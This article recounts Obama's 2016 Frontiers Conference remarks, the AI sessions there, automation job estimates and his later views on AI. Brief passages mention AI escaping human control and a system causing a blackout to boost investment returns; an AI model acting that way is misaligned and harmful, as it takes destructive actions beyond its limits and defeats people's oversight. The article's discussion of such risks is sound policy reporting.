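# Barack Obama's remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference, Pittsburgh, October 2016

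## What was the White House Frontiers Conference?

The White House Frontiers Conference was a one-day meeting on science and technology that President Barack Obama hosted in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, on 13 October 2016, three months before he left office. The University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted it. Obama gave a short prepared speech (the address) and then joined a discussion about medicine (the medicine panel). One part of the programme was devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). The day before the conference, the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the October report), a survey of AI and the policy questions around it.

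The White House expected more than 700 people from universities, companies, government and civil society, according to Campus Technology's *President Obama Talks AI, Space Exploration and More at Carnegie Mellon U*. Attendance was by invitation, but Henry (2016) noted in *Obama to Host Innovation Frontiers Conference, Seeks Nominations for Attendees* that the public could nominate people for a few places. Everyone else could watch a livestream. The organisers divided the conference into five tracks, each covering one "frontier", and the White House (2016) announced speakers for them a week ahead.

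| Track | Subject | Some of the announced speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Health care and precision medicine, meaning treatment fitted to the individual patient | Dean Kamen, inventor; James Park, chief executive of Fitbit |
| Local | Technology and data in cities, transport, education and criminal justice | Anthony Foxx, Secretary of Transportation; the mayors of Pittsburgh and San Francisco |
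| National | AI, machine learning, automation and robotics | Tom Wolf, governor of Pennsylvania; Denis McDonough, White House chief of staff |
| Global | Clean energy and climate information | Astro Teller, head of X, Google's former research laboratory for long-shot projects |
| Interplanetary | Space exploration, including a journey to Mars | Ellen Stofan, chief scientist of NASA |

The National track ran at Carnegie Mellon from 8:30 a.m. until noon. The main plenary began at 1:45 p.m., and Obama came on stage at 3:21.

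Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of WIRED, an American technology monthly, and the White House took the conference's "frontiers" theme and topics from that issue. According to WIRED, he was the first sitting president to guest-edit a magazine. When Robert Capps of WIRED announced the plan in August, he listed AI under "final frontiers", along with space travel. The conference programme listed it under national frontiers, with the stated aim of using it responsibly and for the benefit of all Americans. In the week of the conference, WIRED also published a conversation about AI between Obama, its editor Scott Dadich and Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab (the WIRED interview).

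### Pittsburgh, four weeks before an election

Cristin Dorgelo was chief of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and led the administration's work on AI. She told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that choosing the city had been "simple" and called it a "natural home" for the discussion, the University of Pittsburgh reported on the day of the conference.

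Pittsburgh had lost much of its steel industry and rebuilt its economy around hospitals, universities and technology firms, which made it a convenient example for a president who wanted to argue that science creates jobs. Obama (2016) used it that way in *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University*. Carnegie Mellon was also among the world's leading centres of robotics. Its driverless car Boss had won the 2007 Urban Challenge, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had autonomous vehicles compete in mock city traffic. The university displayed Boss at the conference, together with a newer self-driving Cadillac.

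In September 2016, Uber had begun carrying passengers around Pittsburgh in a small test fleet of self-driving cars, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Obama also had personal ties to the city. He was on his fifth visit to Carnegie Mellon, and the heads of both universities, Subra Suresh and Patrick Gallagher, had served in his administration.

The presidential election was 26 days away, on 8 November, and Obama could not stand again. One purpose of the event, according to Nextgov's *Satellite, data projects on White House agenda* (2016), was to burnish his record on technology before he left. Henry had read the plans similarly in September. A president at that stage can publish plans and award grants, but must leave most of the follow-through to a successor. John Holdren, the director of OSTP, told reporters that most of the initiatives had support in both parties and that he hoped the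 next administration would continue them, MeriTalk reported.

### The $300 million, and whether any of it was for AI

In the address Obama announced federal and private commitments of more than $300 million. The breakdown in FedScoop's *White House eyes new frontiers with $300M in cross-sector tech investments* has four items:

- $165 million in public and private money for cities that use technology and data on problems such as traffic congestion. Nearly $65 million of this was grants from the Department of Transportation.
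- $70 million from the National Institutes of Health for research on the brain.
- $50 million for small satellites. NASA put up $30 million for partnerships with private companies, and the other $20 million was a purchase: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was buying images from the satellite company Planet.
- $16 million for the Precision Medicine Initiative, a national research study that pools participants' health data.

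These add up to $301 million, with no separate amount for AI. Some accounts from the time give a different impression. The American Geosciences Institute (2016) listed AI among the fields the money would help to cover, and CDRinfo's *New U.S. Federal Investments Cover Technology Initiatives, AI, Small-satellite broadband* (2016) mentioned AI in its headline and opening sentence, but neither gave a figure for it.

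The mix-up probably comes from the White House fact sheet. Benton Foundation's *Harnessing the Possibilities of Science, Technology, and Innovation* includes an extract that lists the release of the October report with the grants, under a sentence about "$300 million in announcements", but gives no sum for the report.

The White House announced no funding specifically for AI at the conference, though some of the money may still have paid for it. The closest was a few million dollars for smart traffic signals on the main roads into and across Pittsburgh, part of the city's share of nearly $11 million in the transport grants. The National Science and Technology Council listed traffic management among the ways AI was already being used, and reported that in some places it had cut waiting times, energy use and emissions by as much as 25 percent.

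### AI in 2016

Practitioners did not agree on a definition of AI at the time. Some used the term loosely for any computer system whose behaviour people would normally think requires intelligence. Others reserved it for systems that solve complex problems rationally, or that act to achieve their goals in whatever circumstances they meet. People also tended to stop calling a problem AI once it had a well-known solution, and to treat it as routine data processing instead.

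Most of the excitement was about **machine learning**, in which a rule is derived from data instead of written by programmers. The National Science and Technology Council used the example of an online company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company gathers a large set of past log-in attempts, each labelled as fraudulent or not, and splits the set in two. It chooses a model, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. It also chooses an objective function, a formula that gives a high score to parameter settings that match the first set of examples well and keep the rule simple. Training is the search for settings with a high score. The company then tests the trained model on the second set, which was not used in training, to check that the rule also works on new log-ins.

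Deep learning, a branch of machine learning, uses many layers of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. In image recognition, the first layer might pick out simple patterns in the picture, the second might pick out patterns among those, and so on, sometimes through more than a hundred layers. The idea was older, but from about 2010 researchers had far more data, better training methods and faster computers. The results surprised even specialists. In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest for programs that identify what a photograph shows, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. The human error rate on the same measure is about 5 percent.

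That comparison applies only to one contest and one way of counting errors, and it did not mean that computers could see as people do. For many of these models, researchers could construct images that looked like random noise to a person but that the model labelled, with high confidence, as a particular object. Researchers also usually could not explain simply why a trained model worked. They could inspect every number in it, but there were too many to interpret.

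In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has vastly more possible positions than chess, and many experts had thought such a win was still about a decade away.

AlphaGo is an example of **narrow AI**, a system for one kind of task. It played Go better than almost anyone but could not label a photograph or translate a sentence. **General AI** would be a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. None existed in 2016, but a hypothetical example is a single program that could learn Go, diagnose an illness and draft a contract, each as well as a competent person.

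**Automation** is a machine doing physical or mental work that a person might previously have done, as when a self-driving taxi takes over from a driver. Economists distinguish it from cases in which a machine makes a worker better at the job. In 2016 research that the council cited, for example, Dayong Wang and colleagues had an AI system and a human pathologist judge whether images of lymph node cells showed cancer. The system alone was wrong 7.5 percent of the time and the pathologist alone 3.5 percent. Combining the two reduced the error rate to 0.5 percent.

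### A summer of consultation

The administration had spent much of 2016 asking outsiders what the government should do about artificial intelligence. Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, opened the process in early May with a blog post, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that announced a series of workshops and a working group of federal agencies. The later report took the same title. Felten was enthusiastic about the technology but named two worries. AI would create some jobs and phase out others, and AI systems could behave in surprising ways just as people were coming to rely on them to inform decisions and run machinery.

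The same month, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate science policy, chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, ranging from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's staff. Its job was to follow the technology's progress in government, in industry and abroad, share what agencies were learning about it, and advise on policy.

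OSTP first planned four public workshops, as Fortune (2016) reported at the time, and ended up holding five.

| Date | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium |
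| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council; New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

The Pittsburgh workshop, held at one of the two universities that would host the Frontiers Conference less than four months later, covered technical ways to keep AI systems safe and under control. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, set out the problems for the 17 experts on the programme. One was how a self-driving car that enters a construction zone on a rainy night can safely get its human driver's attention and hand over control. Another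 was how engineers can be sure that a system stays safe when it goes on learning, and so changes its behaviour, after they have tested it. A third was what happens when a system has to deal with other developers' AI systems that are also learning.

William Scherlis, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who organised the event, argued that the field was young enough to build safety into its ordinary engineering practice if it acted soon. According to the programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), speakers at a smaller technical meeting the day before included Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google Brain and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

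In June OSTP also published a request for information, inviting anyone to send written comments on the workshops' topics. It closed on 22 July with 161 responses, which OSTP made public on 6 September. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, sent one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, also sent one, according to its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The commenters mostly agreed that broad rules for AI research or practice would be a mistake for the time being. They preferred that agencies adapt existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety, where AI made this necessary.

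The subcommittee wrote the October report after these exchanges, and the White House released it on 12 October with a separate plan for federally funded AI research. On a call with reporters that day, Felten attributed the timing to an explosion of interest in the technology. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016) counts 23 recommendations in the October report. The administration promised another study, on automation and jobs, and published it on 20 December as *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (the December report).

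## What did Obama say about AI, automation and government?

Obama mentioned artificial intelligence by name twice at the conference, praising it both times in his address. He discussed automation and government during the medicine panel, where he did not use the term. The Public Papers, the official edition of presidents' speeches, list the panel at about 2:05 p.m. and the address at 3:21 p.m., although Obama ended the address by opening the panel.

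### The address

Obama spent most of the speech arguing that science is the source of American strength. His examples included Benjamin Franklin's kite, the women who solved the equations for spaceflight and the engineers who built the Internet. He argued that only science could bring cleaner energy, cure cancer and keep the American economy ahead of its competitors. The country therefore needed everyone who might be good at science, he said, including girls, children from poor families and immigrants.

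He then criticized politicians who reject scientific findings. He mocked people who call climate change a hoax, and alluded to a senator who had brought a snowball into the Senate chamber to show that the planet was not warming. His larger complaint was that the same people were trying to gut research funding. He said earlier research funding had led to GPS, MRI scanners and Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. Siri is an AI product, so this was the closest he came to arguing for public spending on AI, but he did not describe it that way.

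Obama first mentioned AI by name early in his remarks, while discussing Pittsburgh's recovery from the decline of steel. He called the city a birthplace of some of the world's most advanced AI and robotics systems, and also mentioned its hospitals, its universities and the self-driving cars being tested on its streets. He said all of these could create new jobs.

Obama mentioned AI a second time near the end, when he thanked the audience for its work and said they were harnessing AI, along with big data, robotics and automation, "for the good of all of us". His compliments followed the order of the conference's five tracks, so he probably mentioned AI there because it had a track. He didn't discuss risk or tie AI to a policy in either mention.

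He also described the presidency as a "relay race", in which each president runs a leg and hands on the baton. He wanted the work of his eight years to be permanent and its partnerships with universities and companies to outlast him. He spoke briefly about the new funding, then closed by talking about Nathan Copeland, a man paralysed since a car accident in 2004, whom he had met half an hour earlier. Implants in Copeland's brain let him move a robotic arm and feel pressure on its fingers. The two had shaken hands and bumped fists.

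### The medicine panel

Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer for the New Yorker, moderated the discussion. Obama's fellow panellists were Kafui Dzirasa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at Duke University; Riccardo Sabatini, a physicist who applied machine learning to genomes at the company Human Longevity; and Zoë Keating, a cellist who had become a patient advocate after her husband's lung cancer.

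Two of them brought up AI. Sabatini described using it to model how a drug would act in a particular person's body. Keating imagined an AI that would go through her records and point things out to her doctor, with a human still there to guide the patient.

Obama replied by talking about data and incentives, according to the White House transcript (2016). A cancer researcher had typically worked with a small set of samples from a nearby teaching hospital. The Precision Medicine Initiative was meant to replace this with a shared database of perhaps a million volunteers. He wanted patients to own their medical records, software companies to make them easy to transfer, and insurers to pay doctors for results instead of for each test or visit.

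Gawande worried about data theft because hackers had already taken his government clearance records. Obama accepted that security would get harder but said, without offering evidence, that a fragmented health system gave hackers at least as many openings as an integrated one. Even if he was right, a single break-in at a pooled database could expose far more people.

Obama brought up automation when Gawande asked him why science seemed to be under attack. He answered that any scientific revolution challenges the way things are, and that when knowledge grows quickly it upsets systems people already depend on for a living. He gave the example of self-driving cars, saying that a "huge percentage" of Americans drove for a living, often a pretty good one, and would understandably worry. He added that Uber was already fighting the owners of taxi medallions, the licences that many cities require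 for a cab, and that "driverless Uber" would be harder still.

He then applied the same reasoning to health care. He said some critics of the Affordable Care Act, his health insurance law, had legitimate objections, but others were protecting their income. He used the drivers as an example of why people resist change, and did not say how many jobs automation would affect, when it would do so, or what should be done about it.

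### How many driving jobs?

The administration published its own estimate ten weeks later, in the Executive Office of the President's December report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that automated vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing full-time and part-time jobs.

The economists began with occupations that consist mainly of driving and estimated the share of jobs at risk in each. Their estimates were lower where drivers have other duties that are hard to automate, such as looking after the children on a school bus. The economists left out workers such as travelling salespeople, who might get more done while the car drove itself.

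| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Mean hourly wage | Share at risk | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | $20.43 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | $16.38 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506,000 | $14.70 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | $19.35 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
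| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | $12.53 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | $19.31 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |

By this count, about 3.7 million people drove for a living, so Obama's "huge percentage" was under 3 percent of the roughly 140 million jobs in the United States at the time. His claim about pay was better supported, at least for truckers and delivery drivers, who earned more than other workers with the same schooling, but taxi drivers did not make a particularly good living.

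The total is also not a forecast of unemployment, because it leaves out any new jobs the technology might create and includes jobs that would change without disappearing. The economists expected the effects to take years or decades, because companies adopt a technology well after it becomes possible. The shares were judgements based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. For delivery drivers, the high figure is three times the low one.

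The uncertainty was greater for the economy as a whole. The Executive Office of the President cited one study that put 47 percent of American jobs at risk from automation over a decade or two and another that put 9 percent at risk. The first study assessed whether a machine could take over an entire occupation. The second examined the separate tasks within each job and found that few jobs consisted entirely of tasks a machine could do.

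Obama had offered drivers sympathy, and his advisers now offered some policies:

- **Training.** They wanted to increase federal spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, enough by their estimate to retrain another 2.5 million people annually. The largest federal programme was then training about 175,000.
- **Unemployment insurance.** Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received it. The advisers wanted every state to pay benefits for 26 weeks, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high or rising fast.
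- **Wage insurance.** If a displaced worker took a job that paid less, the government would make up as much as half of the difference.

One year of the extra training places would have been enough for most or all of the drivers at risk, but the training might not have restored their pay. The same advisers cited research showing that workers who had lost their jobs in earlier decades were still earning at least 10 percent less ten or more years later.

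The advisers opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, expected some people to lack the skills for the new jobs or have trouble finding them, but he did not expect automation to make most people unemployable. He thought the government should help with those problems directly instead of giving up on keeping people in work. The advisers wrote that the country would probably need a more aggressive response if AI displaced far more people than earlier technologies had.

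### Driverless services in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs a taxi service without the safety drivers that Uber's test cars still had in 2016. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day and a state record, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

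There are signs that automation is affecting drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Obama's argument would lead one to expect this, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall is due to Waymo, because fares, demand and the number of drivers may also have changed. If Waymo is responsible, the harm so far includes fewer hours and lower earnings for people who still drive, which a count of lost jobs would not capture.

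In the 2016 estimate, ride-hailing and taxi drivers held a little under a fifth of the jobs that the economists considered at risk, and heavy truck drivers held more than half. Waymo's growth makes Obama's "driverless Uber" look like a good prediction, but it provides little evidence about automation in freight.

### Facts and the "curating function"

Obama then discussed how people argue. He said he was happy to debate what to do about climate change, including with people who preferred to rely on markets or simply adapt to higher seas. He would not debate whether the planet was warming, because scientists were measuring it. He said the Internet had given people unprecedented knowledge but had also made everything look as if it might be true.

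Gawande asked how a country could get back to agreeing on facts. Obama joked that if he had the perfect answer he would run for president. He said people would have to rebuild "some sort of curating function" for online information, one that the public accepted. His model was the era of three television networks, when most viewers trusted the newsreader Walter Cronkite. He conceded that this system was less democratic than it should have been.

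Obama ruled out censorship. He wanted places where people could find reliable information and still argue about what to do with it. He did not say who would run them or who would decide what counted as reliable, and people who already distrust each other would be most likely to disagree on these points. Later in the discussion he gave a less contentious answer, saying that the most important curator was the human brain and that science education would help children learn early to tell true from false.

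### Why not "blow up the system"?

In his last turn on the panel, Obama responded to a view he said he sometimes heard from scientists, technologists and entrepreneurs, that government was beyond repair and they should "blow up the system" or build a parallel society of their own. He said chief executives also came to him with advice on leadership.

Obama said that running a government is different from running a company. A company can make a product for the people who will pay for it, but government has to consider whether poor people can afford the product and whether an app has unintended consequences. He said government also takes on problems that nobody else wants, such as caring for veterans. It does this in a large country whose people disagree, using old systems that it cannot simply switch off.

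His example of how to change such a system was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines and medical devices may be sold. His administration had been pressing the agency to rethink its rules for genetic medicine, which raises different questions from a mechanical prosthetic. He did not want to abolish the agency, because somebody had to keep snake oil and harmful products off the market.

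Obama said that government had room for huge improvements in efficiency, which partly concedes a possible objection from technologists that patients suffer when a regulator takes too long. But he argued against walking away from government. He warned that scientists would lose the public support that science depends on unless they argued with people who disagreed with them and settled for imperfect results.

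Obama was talking about medicine and government in general, but his questions about affordability and unintended effects also apply to AI. They are the closest he came in his Pittsburgh remarks to giving a reason for regulating it.

### The WIRED interview

Obama gave his views on AI itself in a WIRED interview rather than in his conference remarks. He recorded the interview with Ito and Dadich at the White House in August, and the magazine put it online on 12 October. According to MIT News, their topics included cybersecurity, self-driving cars, the roles of government, industry and universities, and the lack of diversity in technology.

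Obama distinguished general AI, which he associated with science fiction, from narrow AI, which he called specialised. According to Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*, he was not worried about self-aware machines wiping out humanity. He still thought the idea worth considering because it raised questions about choice and free will that also mattered for specialised AI.

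ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* quotes Obama as saying that AI could create enormous prosperity but could also eliminate jobs, increase inequality and hold down wages. These comments went further than his remarks in Pittsburgh, where he talked about one occupation and the resistance that automation might provoke, but not about how the gains would be shared.

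The interview and the conference are easy to confuse because they came a day apart. Futurism's *Obama* (2016), published on the day of the conference, mentioned the event, but its lead quotation, "The technology is essentially here", came from the interview and not from Obama's remarks in Pittsburgh.

GeekWire (2016) reported only what Obama said and did at the conference, but it changed the sense of one passage. It introduced his "driverless Uber" line as a comment on AI, robotics and automation, and followed it with his next sentence, that the same was true in health care. This makes him seem to predict that machines will replace health workers. In the transcript, however, he goes on to talk about people with a financial interest in the old insurance system.

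### Obama on AI since leaving office

By November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Obama expected a larger disruption. He told The Verge's podcast Decoder, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs*, that the more he looked into AI, the more disruptive he thought it would be. He said the country might have to reconsider the length of the working week and whether to tie health insurance to a job. In undated remarks published by the Obama Foundation, he predicted more economic change over the next five to ten years than the public fully understood.

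In September 2026, Obama warned that AI could be "dangerous" if not properly managed and said Democrats should prepare policies for it, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). He also called for federal AI safety laws and criticised the industry's voluntary standards, according to Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of ‘Potential Catastrophe’ Without Regulation*.

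Obama gave his reasons in a talk at Colgate University in New York State, which the Ukrainian news site InternetUA covered in *Компанії самі це не вирішать* ("Companies won't solve this themselves", 2026). He said AI was entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, in which models do more and more of the work of training and humans do less. In the December report, his advisers had thought it unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years.

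Obama still did not think a machine uprising was the main danger, though he said nobody could rule out a superintelligent system escaping human control. He worried more about a system carrying out an instruction in a disastrous way, such as causing a blackout to raise the return on an investment. He also feared that people would use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. His example of a worker at risk was now a junior lawyer rather than a driver.

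## What did the conference's AI sessions discuss?

Most of the discussion of AI in Pittsburgh took place in the morning's National track, without Obama. Seven researchers gave short talks on projects that were mostly meant to serve the public, and two panels discussed how companies used AI and what problems it raised.

### The morning's programme

Tom Wolf, the governor of Pennsylvania, opened the track by talking about the founding of the United States. He asked what could have been more innovative at the time than a document declaring that all men are created equal. According to a University of Pittsburgh report that week, he said Pennsylvania was an old and modest state but had innovation in its character.

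The short talks came in two groups, with the industry panel between them. An outline schedule published by CASE, an association for university fundraising and communications staff, lists these speakers:

| Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya Berger-Wolf | University of Illinois at Chicago | Wildlife conservation |
| Stephen Smith | Carnegie Mellon | Traffic congestion in Pittsburgh |
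| Suchi Saria | Johns Hopkins University | Health care |
| Robin Murphy | Texas A&M University | Drones for search and rescue |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford University | Maps of poverty |
| Michael Walker | DARPA | The Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated computer security |
| Michael Boninger | University of Pittsburgh | Brain implants for people with disabilities |

The first three had already spoken at the administration's June workshop on AI for social good, as Wright (2016) noted in *The White House Frontiers Conference*. Berger-Wolf's software recognises individual animals in photographs by their markings, such as a zebra's stripes, so ecologists can count a population without catching and tagging the animals. Smith's traffic signals set their own timings based on the vehicles approaching each junction. The University of Pittsburgh credited AI with saving more people from sepsis,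 a life-threatening reaction to infection, but gave no figures.

Murphy argued that AI matters in a disaster because it speeds up decisions. The technology had helped in 26 disasters since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *5 Things I Learned About AI at President Obama’s Frontiers Conference*, an attendee's account. Hurricane Matthew had struck the south-eastern United States days earlier, and Murphy's centre at Texas A&M had released a guide to surveying the damage with drones.

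### Mapping poverty from satellite images

Governments usually measure poverty by sending surveyors to ask households what they own and spend. These surveys are slow and expensive, and many African countries rarely run them. Satellites photograph the whole continent, but a neural network normally needs a great many labelled examples to learn from, and the surveys covered too few places to supply them.

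Ermon and his Stanford colleagues, led by Neal Jean, published a way around this in the journal Science in August 2016. They trained their system in three steps:

1. They started with a network that had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and so could pick out edges, shapes and textures.
2. They trained it to look at a daytime satellite image and predict how bright the same place was at night. Richer places tend to be brighter, and satellites record night lights everywhere, so there was no shortage of examples. To make good predictions, the network had to pick up on features such as roads, waterways and built-up areas, although nobody had told it to look for them.
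3. They used these features to estimate wealth and spending in places that surveyors had visited, then checked the estimates against survey results they had held back.

The second step helps because very poor places are nearly all dark at night, so estimating wealth directly from the lights would do little to distinguish a poor village from a destitute one. Daytime images still show differences between them.

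The method explained 55 to 75 percent of the variation in average household assets between places within the five countries tested (Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda). It did less well on household spending, explaining 37 to 55 percent in the four countries with suitable data. These are good results for a method that uses only free or cheap images once trained. Because the estimates are averages for a village or neighbourhood, an aid agency could use such a map to choose districts, as Pittsburgh Magazine suggested, but not to find poor families who live among richer ones. The method also needs some surveys to learn from, so it can fill the gaps between them but not replace them.

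### The brain implant, and how much of it was AI

Boninger called the brain "the next moonshot", according to Elaine Vitone, who covered the talk for the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. He showed a video of a young father, paralysed from the neck down, using the team's technology to take his girlfriend's hand for the first time in years, although he could not feel it.

The team's next goal was to restore touch. Working with the University of Chicago, the Pittsburgh researchers placed electrodes in Nathan Copeland's motor cortex, which controls movement, and his sensory cortex, which registers touch. He became the first person to feel touch through a brain-controlled prosthetic limb. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues published the results in Science Translational Medicine on the day of the conference.

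The system sends signals in both directions. When Copeland thinks about moving the arm, electrodes in his motor cortex pick up the activity of nearby brain cells, and a computer translates the pattern into a movement. When something presses on the robot's fingers, sensors measure the force, and the computer sends small pulses of current into his sensory cortex, which he feels as pressure in his own hand. In one test, the researchers blindfolded him and touched the robot's fingers one at a time. He named the right finger 84 percent of the time, which is far better than guessing, though the result comes from only one person.

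Pittsburgh Magazine wrote that such an arm "benefited from AI technology", giving the example of Jan Scheuermann, an earlier volunteer who had moved a robotic arm with her thoughts. This is a fair description of how the arm's movement is controlled. Researchers can't predict what a particular person's brain cells will do when that person wants to reach left, so they record the activity during known movements and fit a rule to the recordings. This is machine learning, though it is simple compared with deep learning. The sense of touch, which was the new achievement in 2016, depended mainly on surgery, electrodes and knowledge of the brain. The computer converted force into current using a rule the researchers had set themselves.

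### The contest between machines

Walker ran DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which held its final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven computer systems competed without human help. The organisers gave them all the same unfamiliar programs, containing deliberate security flaws. Each system had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and show that it could exploit the same flaws in its rivals' copies. A system lost points if a repair stopped a program from working or slowed it down, because otherwise the safest strategy would have been to switch everything off.

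The leading systems combined two methods of finding flaws. In fuzzing, a system feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for a crash. This is fast but can miss a flaw that only a very specific input will trigger. In symbolic execution, the system treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out what value would make the program reach a particular line of code. This can find the rare input but quickly becomes too slow as programs grow. Alternating between the two methods offsets some of the weaknesses of each. Neither depends on machine learning, so the contest counted as AI only in a looser sense.

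The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. The company received $2 million. Mayhem then competed against the world's best human teams at the DEF CON hacking convention and finished last. In 2016 machines could do the whole job without human help, and within minutes according to the University of Pittsburgh, but leading human experts still did it better.

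Walker said that automation could remove a built-in disadvantage for defenders. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, usually by hand and often months after the software has gone into use. But attackers can use the same tools to search for flaws, and the contest rewarded systems for doing so. Whether automation favours defence depends on who runs it first and how quickly owners install the repairs. Pittsburgh Magazine also reported that automated defence is limited because the people who write the systems make mistakes.

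### The industry panel

Issie Lapowsky, a writer for WIRED, moderated "Best Practices in AI", which ran for a little under an hour. The panellists were Jeannette Wing of Microsoft Research, Françoise Beaufays of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Guruduth Banavar of IBM and Raffi Krikorian, who led engineering at the Uber centre developing self-driving cars.

Four of their employers had founded the Partnership on AI with Amazon, announcing it on 28 September, about two weeks before the conference. Its stated purpose was to study and recommend good practice in areas such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and to help the public understand the technology. It said it did not intend to lobby governments. It had no power over its members, so its recommendations would work only if companies chose to follow them, even when that cost them money.

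*White House Prepares for Rise of the Machines* (2016), in the investment newsletter Wall Street Daily, described the panel as the Partnership's latest attempt to calm fears about robots. That probably overstates the Partnership's role, since a journalist asked the questions and Uber was not one of the founders. Still, all five panellists worked for companies with a commercial interest in AI, which may have influenced what they said about its risks.

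According to the newsletter, LeCun talked mostly about what machines could not do. Researchers did not know how to give them common sense, because they did not know how to make them learn by observing the world. He called this "one mountain we need to climb" and said nobody knew how many more lay behind it. The image-recognition systems of the time learned from pictures that people had labelled, whereas a baby learns that things fall by dropping them.

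LeCun still held this view in early 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that AI did not come close to animals or humans in understanding the physical world or in planning. But he also admitted surprise at how well systems had learned by predicting text. Language models now handle many everyday questions that would have counted as tests of common sense in 2016, so his objection applies to fewer abilities than it did then.

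Banavar said that people who work alongside machines need to trust them, and that building this trust would take time. But people can also come to trust an unreliable system over time, so a hospital deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic program would need to know how often it is wrong and for which patients.

### "Challenges of AI" and Denis McDonough's panel

The second panel is harder to reconstruct because it does not appear in the outline schedule. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU, Pitt To Host Obama, White House Frontiers Conference* (2016), Andrew Moore, the dean of its School of Computer Science, was due to join a discussion called "Challenges of AI". Separately, University of Washington's *UW law professor Ryan Calo to join experts at White House conference* (2016) announced that Denis McDonough, Obama's chief of staff, would moderate a panel on which Calo would discuss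 how regulation could help make AI safe.

These were probably the same panel, since the industry panel already had a moderator and no other panel is known from that morning. The track's list of speakers also included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, who had organised a series of workshops on privacy. They may have joined the panel too. If so, one of the president's closest aides spent part of the morning questioning academics about the dangers of AI and what government should do about them.

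Li worried that too few Americans were studying computer science to supply the workforce that AI would need. Student numbers were rising steeply at the time, but so was companies' demand for specialists, and universities were losing some of the people who would have taught the new students. The government shared her concern. Wright, Hager and Mynatt (2016) noted in *Thoughts from White House Frontier’s Conference* that the federal research plan released the day before the conference called for a study of the AI workforce. Moore joked that in 2036 the country would see its last president who was not a computer scientist.

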